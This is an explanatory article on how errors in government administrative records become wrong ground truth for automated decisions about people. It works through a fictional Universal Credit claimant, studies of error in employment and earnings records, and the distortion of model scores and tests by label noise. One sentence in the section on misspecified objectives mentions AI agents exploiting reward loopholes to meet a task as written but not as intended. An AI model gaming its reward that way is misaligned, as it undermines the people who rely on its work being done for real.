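# When Administrative Records Serve as Ground Truth for Automated Decisions About People

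## What are administrative records, and when do they serve as ground truth?

Administrative records are the entries that public bodies make about people and property while running their programmes. Schools record exam results, hospitals record admissions, and tax offices record salaries. ADR UK's *What is administrative data?*, a guide from a British programme that gives researchers access to such data, also lists births, deaths, marriages and the electoral register. Staff make these entries in order to pay, treat, tax or register people, seldom with statisticians or software developers in mind.

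Governments also use these records to automate decisions about people. An automated system needs a set of answers to treat as correct, usually called ground truth in machine learning. When those answers come from administrative records, a wrong entry can give the system the wrong target, even if the software works as designed.

### Label, target, objective and ground truth

Denise Hallam, an invented claimant, rents a flat in England. In 2023 she lost her job, claimed Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes, and asked for an advance on her first payment. The official who handled the request saw that the address on her tenancy agreement differed from the one on her claim, suspected fraud and turned her down. Denise had moved house the week before, but nobody corrected the file, which still records her request as fraudulent.

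Suppose the benefits department now builds a model to spot fraudulent requests. It collects many thousands of old requests, each with facts about the claim and a recorded outcome. That outcome is the label, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines as the "answer" or "result" portion of an example. Denise's label is "fraud". The target is the outcome the developers want the system to predict, which here is whether a request is fraudulent.

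The objective is the quantity that training tries to make as small (or as large) as possible. For a yes-or-no target a common choice is log loss. Write y = 1 for a request with the label "fraud" and y = 0 for any other, and let p be the model's estimate of the probability of fraud. The loss on one request is then

loss = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

and training adjusts the model to bring down the total over all the old requests. Denise has y = 1. If the model gives her a 10% chance of fraud, her case adds about 2.3 to the total. If it gives her 90%, her case adds about 0.1. So the objective favours a high fraud score for a woman who committed no fraud. One case among thousands hardly matters. But if officials often turned down people who had just moved, the model will pick up a recent move as a sign of fraud, and its loss will go down as it does so.

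Definitions of ground truth differ on whether it must match reality. Google's glossary first defines it as "reality", the thing that actually happened, but then notes that the records may be imperfect. For example, a university may not have recorded every graduation correctly. The international standard on AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), uses the term for the value of the target variable attached to a particular case, and notes that this value need not match the real world. The ground truth about Denise is that she was honest by Google's first definition, but "fraud" by the standard's. The standard's usage better describes what happens inside a system, so ground truth here means the answers that developers train a system on, check it against or tell it to enforce, on the assumption that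 they are correct.

An objective is misspecified when a system can meet it exactly as written and still miss what its makers wanted. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on general-purpose AI, treats some gap between the proxy M and the intended goal G (M ≠ G) as inevitable, because nobody knows how to turn implicit preferences into an explicit function without loss. A fraud model has a simpler goal than a general-purpose assistant, and much of its gap can come from the labels alone. In the better-known cases in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), AI agents exploited a loophole in the reward to satisfy a task as defined but not as intended. A model that learns from Denise's file can miss its goal without exploiting a loophole, just by learning accurately from the file.

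### Learning, matching and applying rules

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs Universal Credit, paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024/25. According to its published description, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP uses a model to score requests before payment and pass the riskiest to an official, who decides. The model's target variable comes from "historic Advances outcome data", but DWP withholds most other details of the training data.

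*Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a separate fairness assessment by DWP, treats officials' decisions as ground truth. Where the model flagged a request and an official then denied payment, DWP counts the flag as correct. Elsewhere, the assessment describes these requests as "confirmed to be fraudulent". DWP's finding that the model is around three times more effective than random selection relies on the same decisions. DWP mixes randomly chosen requests with the risky ones and does not tell officials which are which, so a high score cannot sway their decisions. This removes one kind of circularity, but officials may still judge incorrectly, since someone who misreads a tenancy agreement will misread it in a random case too.

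Officials still make the final decision in this arrangement, and DWP stresses this. The department stated in a written answer of October 2026, UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it uses no AI or machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. The Advances model is consistent with that answer because it refers requests to staff for review before payment. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported a trial of a model that selects existing claims for review, again with staff making the decisions.

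A record can serve as ground truth without any machine learning. Suppose Denise claims Universal Credit again, and the department compares her details with a list of bank accounts. The software has to identify which entries are hers, a step that statisticians call record linkage. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, distinguishes two kinds of linkage error. A false match links her to someone else's entry, perhaps that of another Denise Hallam with the same birthday and £20,000 in savings, which is above the benefit's £16,000 limit. A missed match fails to find an entry that is hers, which might happen if an identity register still listed her under a former surname. The reference list is the ground truth here, and both the list and the link have to be right. Matching is routine enough in Britain to have its own statutory guidance, the Cabinet Office's *Code of Data Matching Practice for the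 National Fraud Initiative* (2015), which the government last updated in August 2026.

Fixed rules are simpler still, because they involve no model or prediction. Each month Denise's employer reports her pay to the tax authority, and DWP's computers take 55 pence off her benefit for every pound of take-home pay. If her award before earnings is £1,100 and she takes home £900, the deduction is £495 and she gets £605. If the employer types £1,900 by mistake, the computers still calculate correctly from the reported figure, but the deduction becomes £1,045 and she gets £55.

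Many well-known failures of automated government were of this sort and involved no machine learning. Australia's Robodebt scheme took welfare recipients' annual income from tax office records, spread it evenly over the fortnights of the year, compared the result with the earnings they had declared, and raised debts from the difference. Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, produced fraud findings largely from discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. Calling these "AI failures" misplaces the fault, because better algorithms would not have recovered fortnightly earnings from a yearly total.

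Learning, matching and rule-based systems all have this problem because each starts from the record. Unless someone builds in a separate check, the software can't distinguish Denise's true pay from a typing error. A wrong match or rule input affects Denise herself, and she may be able to trace it to one entry, but a wrong label mostly affects other people who resemble her in some respect. They have never seen her file, so they would find it much harder to work out why the system picked them.

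### What counts as an error

Whether an entry is wrong depends on what it is supposed to do. The entry for Denise's monthly pay reports a fact that exists apart from the record. It is wrong if it differs from that fact, and a payslip can show whether it does. The ONS lists causes of such errors, including mistakes in typing, classifying cases and cleaning the data, as well as people who leave the country but stay on the register.

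When someone uses arrests to measure crime, each arrest record stands in for a crime. If the police arrested Denise for shoplifting and released her the same evening because they had the wrong woman, the entry would have the correct name, date and shop. It would be accurate as a record of an arrest but false as a record of a crime, and the actual thief would have a clean record. Correcting spellings or dates would not fix this problem. The ONS calls it validity error, meaning that the data measure a different concept from the one the user needs.

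A proxy label is a stand-in that a model learns from. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses Y* for the outcome that decision-makers care about but cannot observe, and Y for the recorded outcome that a model predicts in its place. Its examples include medical need and the cost of care, creditworthiness and loan default, job performance and a supervisor's reviews, and reoffending and re-arrest. Denise's refused advance fits the same pattern, because the file reliably shows only that an official turned her down. Google's developer guide *Datasets* recommends direct labels over proxies but accepts that developers often cannot get direct labels.

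The harm a proxy does depends on whether its errors are random or systematic. A model trained on arrests might still rank people by risk fairly well if the errors were random, but they are probably systematic. Police focus more on poorer neighbourhoods, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives this as a reason why American crime data are biased against Black citizens. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) observes that researchers have often assumed random noise anyway. When the error is systematic, a model that predicts re-arrest well may still predict reoffending poorly.

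The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that "a poor target variable cannot be ironed out with additional data." A million arrest records measure policing more precisely than a thousand do, but they still record arrests rather than crimes. Ordinary testing does not reveal the problem either, because developers normally score a model against more of the same records. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of child welfare, where critics suspect that screening tools simply flag the families who deal most with social services. A high accuracy score would not rule this out if the outcome used in the test also came from contact with social services.

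Some records, called constitutive records, create the fact they record. In England, the buyer of a registered flat becomes its legal owner when the Land Registry enters the buyer's name, not when the buyer pays or signs the transfer. If a forger sells the flat and the registry registers the buyer, the buyer holds the legal title until someone gets the register changed. It makes little sense to ask whether the entry names the true legal owner, since the entry determines who that is. An error in a constitutive record is an entry that the registry should not have made, for example because the deed was forged or the plan showed the wrong plot. Most American counties, by contrast, only keep copies of deeds. Their records are evidence of ownership and can be wrong about who owns a property, so a court may have to decide whose claim is best.

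The same entry can also be constitutive for one use and a stand-in for another. England's land register determines legal title, but a benefits office that searched it for people with undeclared wealth would be using it as a stand-in for wealth. It would be a poor stand-in for somebody who holds a flat on trust for a relative.

### Why agencies use records anyway

The obvious reason to use administrative records is cost, since they already exist. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Using Administrative Data for Monitoring and Evaluation*, written for organisations that evaluate social programmes, recommends them as a cheap way to get large samples. A United Nations handbook for statisticians adds that they spare people from answering questions, but cautions that they are rarely a direct substitute for a survey. DWP used to require every new Universal Credit claimant to attend an appointment,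 where staff checked their circumstances before paying an advance. With 1.4 million advances a year, the department now regards full checks on everybody as inefficient for itself and an extra hurdle for honest claimants. That is a fair point, even if its model made many mistakes.

Records also cover people whom surveys miss. ADR UK's *Getting started with administrative data* says they can include hard-to-reach groups and follow people for longer than a survey could. Surveys get fewer replies than they used to, which *Are administrative data the answer*, from the British market researchers' society MRS, gives as one reason for turning to records. Coverage matters even more for decisions than for research, because an agency has to decide on benefits for everyone eligible, not just a sample.

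Some records also have legal standing. An English court accepts a certified copy of a birth entry as evidence of the birth. Regulations normally require DWP to calculate an employee's earnings from what the employer reported to the tax authority. An official who follows the record therefore has a legal basis for paying Denise or refusing her, which a survey answer would not provide, however accurate it was. This partly explains why agencies treat records as true even when they know that some are wrong.

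The records are often good. A payroll system produces Denise's pay figure in the month she earns it, while a survey interviewer who asked her a year later would get a rounded number from memory, or no answer. The *Administrative Data Quality Document* from Northern Ireland's Public Prosecution Service also finds that administrative data compare well with surveys on size, time span and cost. Where no better source exists, the record becomes the standard by default, and the ONS expects that analysts will usually have no error-free dataset to compare it with.

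However, most of this praise comes from people who produce statistics, and they can tolerate errors that a claimant cannot. If a group is over-represented in the data, a statistician can give its members less weight. If two sources disagree about where someone lives, the ONS can count the person as a fraction in each place. If one entry puts Denise's pay £1,000 too high and another puts a stranger's £1,000 too low, the errors may cancel out in the published average, but Denise still receives £550 too little in benefit that month.

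## How wrong are government records, and how can anyone tell?

Denise can settle a dispute about her own pay entry with a payslip, but nobody can collect payslips from every employee in Britain, and for many other entries no document is more reliable than the entry itself. Statisticians therefore have to estimate how often a register is wrong by comparing it with a second source, checking a small sample by hand, interviewing people again, or building a model in which the truth is unknown and any source can be wrong.

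The accuracy of government records varies a lot with the register and the fact recorded. New Zealand's tax records are much more accurate than a survey on who had a job, but the Dutch employment register is less accurate than a survey on who had a temporary contract.

### Kinds of error

In a catalogue published in April 2023, the ONS sorts errors in administrative data into measurement, representation and processing errors. Measurement error is a gap between the entry about someone and the fact the user wants to know. One example is using arrests to measure crime. Another is inconsistency, as when two clerks would put the same job in different categories.

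Representation error concerns who appears in the file. A file can leave people out or overcount them. For example, a hospital may register one patient twice. Family doctors' lists in England include people who stay for only a few months, so they overstate the population if a resident is defined as someone who stays for at least a year.

Processing error happens while staff prepare the data. For example, a typing slip may record an 80-year-old as 180. Analysts can also introduce errors when they fill gaps with estimated values or use addresses to sort people into households. The ONS also counts mistakes in record linkage as processing error.

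A simple check of the file will catch a recorded age of 180. Finding a person who is missing from the file, or a plausible but incorrect salary, requires outside evidence.

### Comparing two sources

*Employment misclassification in survey and administrative reports* (Hyslop and Townsend, 2016) compared a New Zealand household survey with the monthly returns that employers file with the tax department. It covered eight yearly rounds of the survey, starting in 2002/03, and included only people aged 20 to 64 with no self-employment. A person counted as employed in a year if the source showed any earnings for that year. The two sources disagreed on employment in 6.6% of cases.

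When two sources disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least 6.6%. The sum is higher if both are sometimes wrong about the same person, because then they agree and the comparison misses both errors. The comparison also doesn't show which source is wrong when they disagree.

The overlap between two lists can also show how many people one of them misses. If 900 of the 1,000 people on a second list also appear in a register, the register probably covers about 90% of the population. The estimate is sound only if being on one list does not affect the chance of being on the other. People who avoid officials may well be on neither list, which makes the register look more complete than it is.

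Disagreement can be much larger. *Measuring temporary employment* (Pavlopoulos and Vermunt, 2015) linked the Dutch Labour Force Survey to the register kept by the country's employee insurance agency, for 11,632 people aged 25 to 55. Of those with a temporary contract in the register, 50.2% had a permanent one in the survey. Either source could be wrong. Some workers may have reported a permanent job because their employer had promised them one, and the register could be out of date because employers usually sent in their data only once a year.

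### Checking a sample by hand

An audit sample avoids this problem by finding the true values for a few randomly chosen cases. Scholtus, Bakker and van Delden (2015), in *Modelling Measurement Error to Estimate Bias in Administrative and Survey Variables*, used one to test Dutch sales tax (VAT) records. These records cover businesses, but the method would also work for people. Two senior experts rechecked the survey returns of about 50 firms in each of eight industries, and the researchers treated the corrected figures as true.

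Among firms that sell and repair cars, turnover in the VAT records had a correlation of 0.98 with true turnover. It was also about a fifth too low. The records would rank these firms by size almost perfectly and still give the wrong size for most of them. One reason is that tax law exempts some activities which the statistics include, so an entry could be correct for the tax office and wrong for the statisticians. Because the error was so regular, the researchers could write down a correction, in millions of euros:

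true turnover ≈ 0.11 + 1.22 × VAT turnover

A firm with €1 million in the VAT records would have a true turnover of about €1.33 million.

Fifty cases can be enough to find a regular error in an amount, because every case adds information about it. Measuring rare yes-or-no errors takes far more cases. If 2% of the entries in a benefits register were wrong, a random sample of 50 would contain no wrong entries 36% of the time. A sample of 1,000 would usually give an estimate between 1% and 3%.

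An audit also requires finding out the truth, which is not always possible. Jenkins and Rios-Avila (2021), in *Reconciling Reports*, doubt that anyone could carry out a genuine audit of people's earnings in practice.

### Asking people again

Another way to check is to ask the same people again. According to Hyslop and Townsend, the economists James Poterba and Lawrence Summers did this in 1986 using repeat interviews from America's main employment survey. If the second interview was correct, as they assumed, the first had recorded about 5% of people without a job as employed and about 2% of people with a job as not employed.

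These two percentages measure different mistakes, and records can contain both. The false-entry rate, α, is the share of people without a trait whom the record lists as having it. The missed-entry rate, β, is the share of people with the trait whom the record lists as lacking it. In the repeat interviews, the trait was having a job, so α was 5% and β was 2%.

The method can miss mistakes that people repeat. Someone who misunderstood the question in March may misunderstand it again in April, and the two answers will then agree. Documents help reduce such mistakes. In Britain's Family Resources Survey, interviewers ask to see a payslip, and Jenkins and Rios-Avila estimate that the spread of errors among people who showed one was a little over half that among people who did not.

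### Treating every source as fallible

The remaining approach does without a source of truth. Hyslop and Townsend used it to find out which of their two sources was wrong. Let e be the true share of people with a job in some year. The tax records have error rates α and β, and the survey has its own, a and b. Then:

share employed in the tax records = (1 − β)e + α(1 − e)

share employed in the survey = (1 − b)e + a(1 − e)

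share employed in both = (1 − β)(1 − b)e + αa(1 − e)

One year of data gives three known shares, too few to solve for five unknowns. If the error rates stay the same, a second year adds three more shares but only one more unknown, the new employment rate, which makes six equations with six unknowns. The employment rate also has to change between the two years, because otherwise the second year only repeats the first.

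The third equation multiplies the error rates of the two sources, which is correct only if their errors are independent. Hyslop and Townsend thought independence was likely. Survey respondents forget when a job ended, whereas the tax data are wrong when someone links them to the wrong person, and these mistakes are largely unrelated. But the errors would not be independent for a worker who is paid in cash and hides the job from both the tax authority and the interviewer. Both sources would then be wrong, and the model would treat their agreement as evidence that both were right.

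The tax records did much better than the survey. The survey recorded between 10% and 16% of people without a job as employed, and missed about 3% of those who had one. The tax records recorded fewer than 3% of people without a job as employed, and missed between 1% and 4% of those who had one. Allowing for these small errors still raised the estimated employment rate by about two percentage points. However, Hyslop and Townsend could rule out the possibility that the tax records were error-free only for men, not for women or for the sample as a whole.

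Pavlopoulos and Vermunt needed a more complex model because an error in the Dutch register could last for months. In their hidden Markov model, each person has an unobserved true contract type each month. The model estimates how often people's true contract types change and how often each source is wrong. It also allows the probability of an error in the register to depend on whether the previous entry was wrong.

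This dependence was strong. Errors tended to persist once they were in the register, and they almost never followed a correct entry. Pavlopoulos and Vermunt concluded that the register contained more error than the survey, even though 40% of the survey's answers came from another member of the household. This is probably because contract type matters little to the register's main users, the Dutch agencies that work out social security contributions and housing allowances from it. They have more reason to get the pay figures right.

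Errors in records distort estimates of change even more. In the survey, 5.7% of people with a temporary contract had a permanent one three months later, and in the register 8.5% did. The corrected figure was 3.2%. *Measurement error* (Pankowska, 2020) uses a simple example to explain why both sources were too high. Suppose 5% of people change status between two dates, and 5% of entries are wrong at each date, independently of one another. Of 1,000 people, 50 change and 950 do not. About 90 of the 950 will appear to change because one of their two entries is wrong, and about 45 of the 50 real changes will show up. The data will then show about 135 changes instead of 50.

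### Earnings

Earnings are the most studied case, and the one closest to Denise's. *Finite Mixture Models for Linked Survey and Administrative Data* (Jenkins and Rios-Avila, 2021) describes two generations of research. Researchers in the first generation treated tax or payroll records as the truth and attributed every difference to errors in the survey. They typically found that low earners overstated their pay and high earners understated it, which some attributed to embarrassment.

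In 2007 the economists Arie Kapteyn and Jelmer Ypma suggested that low earners may appear to exaggerate their income in surveys because some are linked to the wrong person's record. Suppose a woman who earns £30,000 answers a survey correctly, but the software links her to the tax record of a stranger who earns £5,000. A researcher who trusts the record will conclude that she is a low earner who exaggerates. When Kapteyn and Ypma applied a model that allowed for such wrong links to data on 400 Swedes aged 50 and over, the apparent exaggeration by low earners largely disappeared.

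Their model still assumed that a correctly linked record was accurate. Jenkins and Rios-Avila dropped that assumption too. In a simplified form of their model, the figure in the record, r, is one of three things:

r = ξ, or ξ + υ, or ζ

Here ξ is the logarithm of the person's true yearly earnings, υ is a mistake in the record, and ζ is the logarithm of another person's earnings. The survey figure can be correct, contain an ordinary error, or contain a further error because the survey asked about recent pay instead of the whole year. Fitting the model then gives the error rates and sizes that best explain the differences between the two sources.

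Kapteyn and Ypma's model of errors in earnings data starts by assuming that a person's survey and administrative figures are both correct if they are almost identical. Their definition of "almost identical" covered 14.8% of their sample. Jenkins and Rios-Avila (2020), in *Modelling Errors in Survey and Administrative Data on Employment Earnings*, applied the model to British data with a stricter definition, which covered 3.4% of people. To see how much this choice matters, they varied the share from 0.25% to 17%. The estimated rate of wrong links between survey and administrative records stayed between 6% and 7%, but the spread of ordinary survey errors grew by 44%.

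The British data combined the Family Resources Survey with employers' year-end tax returns for 5,971 employees in 2011/12. In *Errors in survey and administrative data on employment earnings*, Bollinger, Jenkins and colleagues (2025) also applied the same model to Austria. Reliability in the table is the squared correlation with true earnings, in logarithms, so a perfect measure would score 1.

| Estimate by Bollinger and colleagues | Austria | UK |
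|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error in a correctly linked record | 43% | 32% |
| Chance of a link to the wrong person | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| Reliability of the linked record | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Reliability of the survey | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The survey did better in both countries, although about 95% of its answers contained some error. Most of those errors were small, typically around 10% in the British data. The tax records were exactly right for about two British employees in three, but a typical error in the rest made earnings 43% too high or 30% too low. A wrong link could cause an even larger error, because a stranger's pay has nothing to do with the respondent's. Part of the survey's advantage therefore comes from wrong links. An agency that already knows which tax record belongs to Denise would avoid those, but not mistakes in the record itself.

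The 32% is also uncertain. When Jenkins and Rios-Avila let the errors vary with people's age, sex and type of job, the estimated chance of a record error rose to 47% and that of a wrong link to 6%. In 2011/12, some employers still sent their returns on paper. British employers now report electronically every time they pay someone, and Bollinger and colleagues want to repeat the comparison with newer data. Neither the 32% nor the 47% can be taken as the error rate of the pay figures that DWP uses today.

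New Zealand's earnings data suggest that tax records are more accurate than survey answers. *Earnings Dynamics and Measurement Error in Matched Survey and Administrative Data*, by Hyslop and Townsend, found that earnings were 2% to 4% lower on average in the survey than in the tax data. It also estimated larger errors in the survey, although it did not separately model errors from linking people to the wrong records. Using both sources may be better than choosing between them. In the British data, Jenkins and Rios-Avila combined survey and administrative earnings into an estimate of true earnings with a reliability of about 0.96, assuming their model is right. Statisticians use related models to correct predictions.

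### Linkage error

Studies of linked data often report a match rate, which is the share of people for whom the software found a record. In the British earnings data, the rate was 71% among employees who agreed to the linkage. The ONS warns that this rate does not show whether the links are correct. It recommends measuring precision, the share of links made that are correct, and recall, the share of true matches that the software found.

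Suppose a benefits office checks 1,000 claimants against a list of bank accounts, and 800 of them are on the list. The software makes 760 links, of which 745 are correct. Precision is 98%, recall is 93%, and 15 claimants have a stranger's savings on their file. If the office accepts looser matches on surnames, it may find Denise's account under her former name, but it will probably also link more claimants to strangers' accounts.

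Staff can estimate these rates by reviewing samples of linked and unlinked pairs by hand. They can also look for impossible histories, such as a hospital admission dated after the patient's recorded death. That means either the software joined two people's records or someone registered a living person as dead.

Matching records to people without a unique identifier can cause serious errors. *The problem with criminal records*, by Lageson and Stewart, compared the official state criminal records of 101 people in New Jersey, which the state links to fingerprints, with two background checks on each person, one from a federally regulated company and one from an unregulated "people search" website. For 60% of participants, the regulated check listed at least one charge that was not on their official record, and for 90% it omitted at least one charge that was. The figures for the unregulated checks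 were 50% and 92%. HR Dive quotes Stewart as partly blaming companies that match people by name and date of birth.

These figures count people with at least one error, so the share of wrong entries could be much lower. According to Criminal Legal News, legal aid organisations referred the participants, all of whom had faced at least one charge. They are not typical of job or flat applicants in general. The study also checked private copies against the state's record, so it cannot show how often that record is wrong.

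A national identity number does not prevent every wrong link. Austria links its survey to tax records with personal identifiers and finds a record for 99% of people. Bollinger and colleagues expected fewer wrong links there than in Britain, where records had to be matched on names, postcodes, sex and dates of birth, but the estimated rates were about the same.

### What an average hides

Suppose that 4% of the entries in a pay register are wrong. The error rate might be 4% in every group of workers, or it might be 1% among 900 full-time workers and 31% among 100 part-time workers. That would be 9 wrong entries for full-time workers and 31 for part-time workers, or 40 out of 1,000, which is also 4% overall.

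An average error rate can also combine wrong entries with missed ones. If 1% of claimants commit fraud, a register that lists no fraudsters classifies 99% of claimants correctly, but its missed-entry rate is 100%.

Groups do not always differ this much. The New Zealand sources did not match for 6.9% of women and 6.2% of men, and Hyslop and Townsend found no clear pattern in the error rates of the other groups they examined. They noted that women may be harder to link correctly because they change their names more often. Errors in citizenship records, by contrast, are probably concentrated among immigrants who have since naturalised.

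Using the British earnings data, Jenkins and Rios-Avila estimated that errors in the tax records had more than twice the spread for part-time workers as for full-time workers. With a typical error, the record for a part-timer who earned £12,000 would show about £7,800 or £18,400. Errors were also larger for workers whose employers gave no payslips. Their records tended to understate their pay, and without payslips they have no easy way to prove that the record is wrong. Many people who claim Universal Credit while working have part-time jobs, so an average for all employees could well understate the errors in the records used to set their benefit.

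## How does an error in a record become an error in what a system aims at?

A model trained on past benefit claims learns how often claims of a given kind were recorded as fraudulent, which can differ from how often they were actually fraudulent. A short formula gives the difference between the two rates.

### The formula

Take 1,000 requests that look identical to the model, because every fact it uses is the same. Suppose 100 of them are fraudulent, so the true probability of fraud, p, is 10%. Officials miss 30 of the 100, which makes β 30%. They also record fraud on 18 of the 900 honest requests, which makes α 2%. The file then lists 70 + 18 = 88 frauds, and the recorded frequency, q, is 8.8%. In general:

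q = (1 − β)p + α(1 − p) = α + (1 − α − β)p

Hyslop and Townsend used the same equation for the share of New Zealanders whom tax records show as employed. Here it applies to a group of people whom the model cannot tell apart.

Training pushes the model's score towards q. If the model gives all 1,000 requests the score s, its average log loss is

−q log s − (1 − q) log(1 − s)

which is lowest when s = q. A model that gave the correct probability, 10%, would have a higher loss than one that gave 8.8%.

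*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves a general version of the formula in which α and β can differ from person to person, assuming that α + β is less than 1. If the sum were 1, q would equal α whatever the value of p, and the records would contain no information about fraud. If it were above 1, the people most likely to have committed fraud would be the least likely to have it on record. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) derives the same relation for a family of training objectives, so the problem is not limited to log loss.

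### Equal error rates

If α is 2% and β is 30% for everybody, the formula becomes q = 0.02 + 0.68p.

| True probability of fraud | Score the model learns |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 10% | 8.8% |
| 50% | 36% |
| 71% | 50% |
| 100% | 70% |

A 10-point gap in the true probability becomes a 6.8-point gap in the score, so the scores are wrong, but they are still in the right order. A department with enough staff to review 500 requests a week would therefore choose the same 500 as it would with perfect records.

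The errors do matter when the department uses a fixed threshold. If it stops every payment with a score above 0.5, it will stop only those with a true probability of fraud above about 0.71. With a threshold of 0.75 it would stop nothing, since even a payment that is certain to be fraudulent scores only 0.70. At the low end the scores are too high. A request with a score of 3% has a true probability of about 1.5%, so a forecast of how much fraud a round of checks would uncover could be off by a factor of two if it relied on the scores.

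Menon and colleagues found that if α and β are equal for each person, a threshold of 50% needs no adjustment, even when some people's records are much less reliable than others', because a true probability of 50% still gets a score of 50%. Any other threshold has to change. With an error rate of 10% in both directions, for example, a threshold of 20% has to become 26%. The result is of limited use to a fraud department, which is unlikely to wait for a probability of 50% before looking at a file. The two error rates are also seldom equal.

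Random errors also make learning harder, though less than one might expect. Menon and colleagues trained models to tell handwritten sixes from sevens after giving some of the images the wrong label, more often where the digits were hard to tell apart. With 16% of the labels wrong, an ordinary least-squares model still classified 98.7% of correctly labelled test images accurately. That figure fell to 94.5% with 30% of the labels wrong, and to 69% with 45% wrong. Sixes and sevens are much easier to separate than honest and dishonest claimants, and the researchers had removed the most ambiguous images beforehand. Still, the result explains why developers often regard label errors as a nuisance that enough data will overcome, which is largely true of errors like these.

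### Unequal error rates

Suppose officials often mistake a recent move for a sign of fraud, as one did with Denise. They wrongly record fraud for 1% of honest claimants who have lived at one address for years and 5% of honest claimants who recently moved. In both groups, 5% of requests are truly fraudulent, and officials miss a fifth of the fraud.

| Per 10,000 requests | Settled claimants | Recent movers |
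|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 500 | 500 |
| Fraudulent and recorded as fraud | 400 | 400 |
| Honest but recorded as fraud | 95 | 475 |
| All recorded as fraud | 495 | 875 |

A model whose inputs include whether a claimant has moved learns a rate of 4.95% for settled claimants and 8.75% for movers, even though the two groups have the same actual risk.

This also puts people in the wrong order when the two groups are ranked together. A mover with no chance of committing fraud gets a score of 5%, slightly above a settled claimant with an average chance. A settled claimant would need a true probability of about 9.8% to score as high as an average mover. If the department reviews the requests with the highest scores, it will fill its list with movers and miss requests that are more likely to be fraudulent. No single threshold corrects this, because changing the threshold doesn't change the order.

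Menon and colleagues showed that error rates can vary without changing the order of cases if, among other conditions, errors are most common in borderline cases and become rarer as cases become clearer. Officials who struggle only with ambiguous files might make errors that fit this pattern, but misreading tenancy agreements produces errors that don't, because a recent move makes an honest request look suspicious even when the rest of the file is clear.

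Missed entries can distort a ranking in the same way. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model for predicting homelessness in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its label is recorded use of homelessness services, which misses people who sleep in cars or on friends' sofas. If these people differ from shelter users in the model's input data, the model will score them too low. The researchers reduced the problem by counting shelter use over 12 months, so that every person's period included a winter, when more homeless people in the county come indoors. They expected the same label to work worse in warmer places. Using a 12-month period lowers β without changing any record, but the researchers still describe the labels as likely biased.

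Fairness rules do not necessarily help, since developers usually check them against the same labels. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, point out that most fairness constraints assume that the labels are true. A perfect fraud detector would flag all 500 fraudulent requests in each group and nobody else. Measured against the records, it would find 400 of the 495 recorded frauds among settled claimants (81%) and 400 of the 875 among movers (46%), so it would appear to miss more fraud among movers. A developer who wanted equal detection rates would have to make it flag honest people who had moved.

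### Why testing does not reveal the error

Developers normally test a model on old cases kept out of its training. This shows whether the model has merely memorised its training data, but the labels on those cases came from the same officials who produced the training labels.

On the usual test, which measures agreement with the records, a model that reproduces the records of the 10,000 movers exactly scores 100%, even though only 400 of its 875 flags (about 46%) are right. The perfect detector scores about 94% because it disagrees with the records on the 100 frauds that officials missed and the 475 honest people they accused. Based on these scores, the department would choose the copying model.

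Guerdan and colleagues recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues devised in 2018 for child-welfare models. In the test, you imagine an oracle that predicts the label perfectly and ask what would still worry you about using it. Any remaining worry is about the label itself, since no model could predict it better. The copying model predicts the label perfectly, as the oracle would, and it still accuses 475 honest movers.

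Researchers often don't ask whether the recorded outcome matches the outcome of interest. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on how people make decisions with the help of predictions. In 66 of them, the researchers treated the two outcomes as the same. This was harmless in some cases, such as counting jellybeans in a picture, where they really are the same. But it is risky to apply the results to courts and benefit offices, where the two can differ.

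Testing against records can even lead developers to choose a worse target. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) report an audit that their organisation, Eticas, carried out in 2019 and 2020 on an unnamed Latin American government's child-welfare model. The ministry received the audit report in March 2020, but it has never been published. The model scores 3.9 million children from 280 variables, and local childhood offices use the scores to decide which children to look at first. Officials describe the score as a child's risk of having their rights violated, but the model predicts entry into a protection programme that separates the child from the family. The developers chose this label from five candidates because the model could predict it best.

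Many abused children never enter such a programme. There may be no place for them, a judge may decide against it, or the agency may never hear of the case. A model can predict separations very well and still miss these children, and choosing the label with the best test score makes this more likely. Children with a relative who had been through the agency were almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction. That could reflect real danger in those families or only that the agency already knew them, and the separation records alone are not enough to tell which.

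A more useful check, suggested by Guerdan and colleagues, is to train the model on one label and test it on others that should follow from the same harm. For example, a child-welfare model trained on foster placements should also predict hospital admissions reasonably well. If it does not, the label is probably measuring something about the agency. Good predictions are weaker evidence that the label measures harm, because a family under close watch may be more likely to appear in every file.

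Another option is to calculate how large the label errors would have to be to overturn a result. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) does this for COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants. Its defenders replied that the score was well calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at about the same rate. However, rearrest rates do not count people who reoffend and are never caught.

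Fogliato and colleagues calculated how many white defendants would have to have reoffended without an arrest for the calibration result to fail. They found that 20 would be enough if all of them had a score of 8 out of 10. The number rose to 30 when the researchers allowed at most a tenth of white reoffenders at any score to have escaped arrest. These are worst cases. Nobody knows whether there were 20 such people or what scores they had, and the calculation assumes for simplicity that the police caught every Black reoffender. Still, it shows that the defenders' test could prove little about crime.

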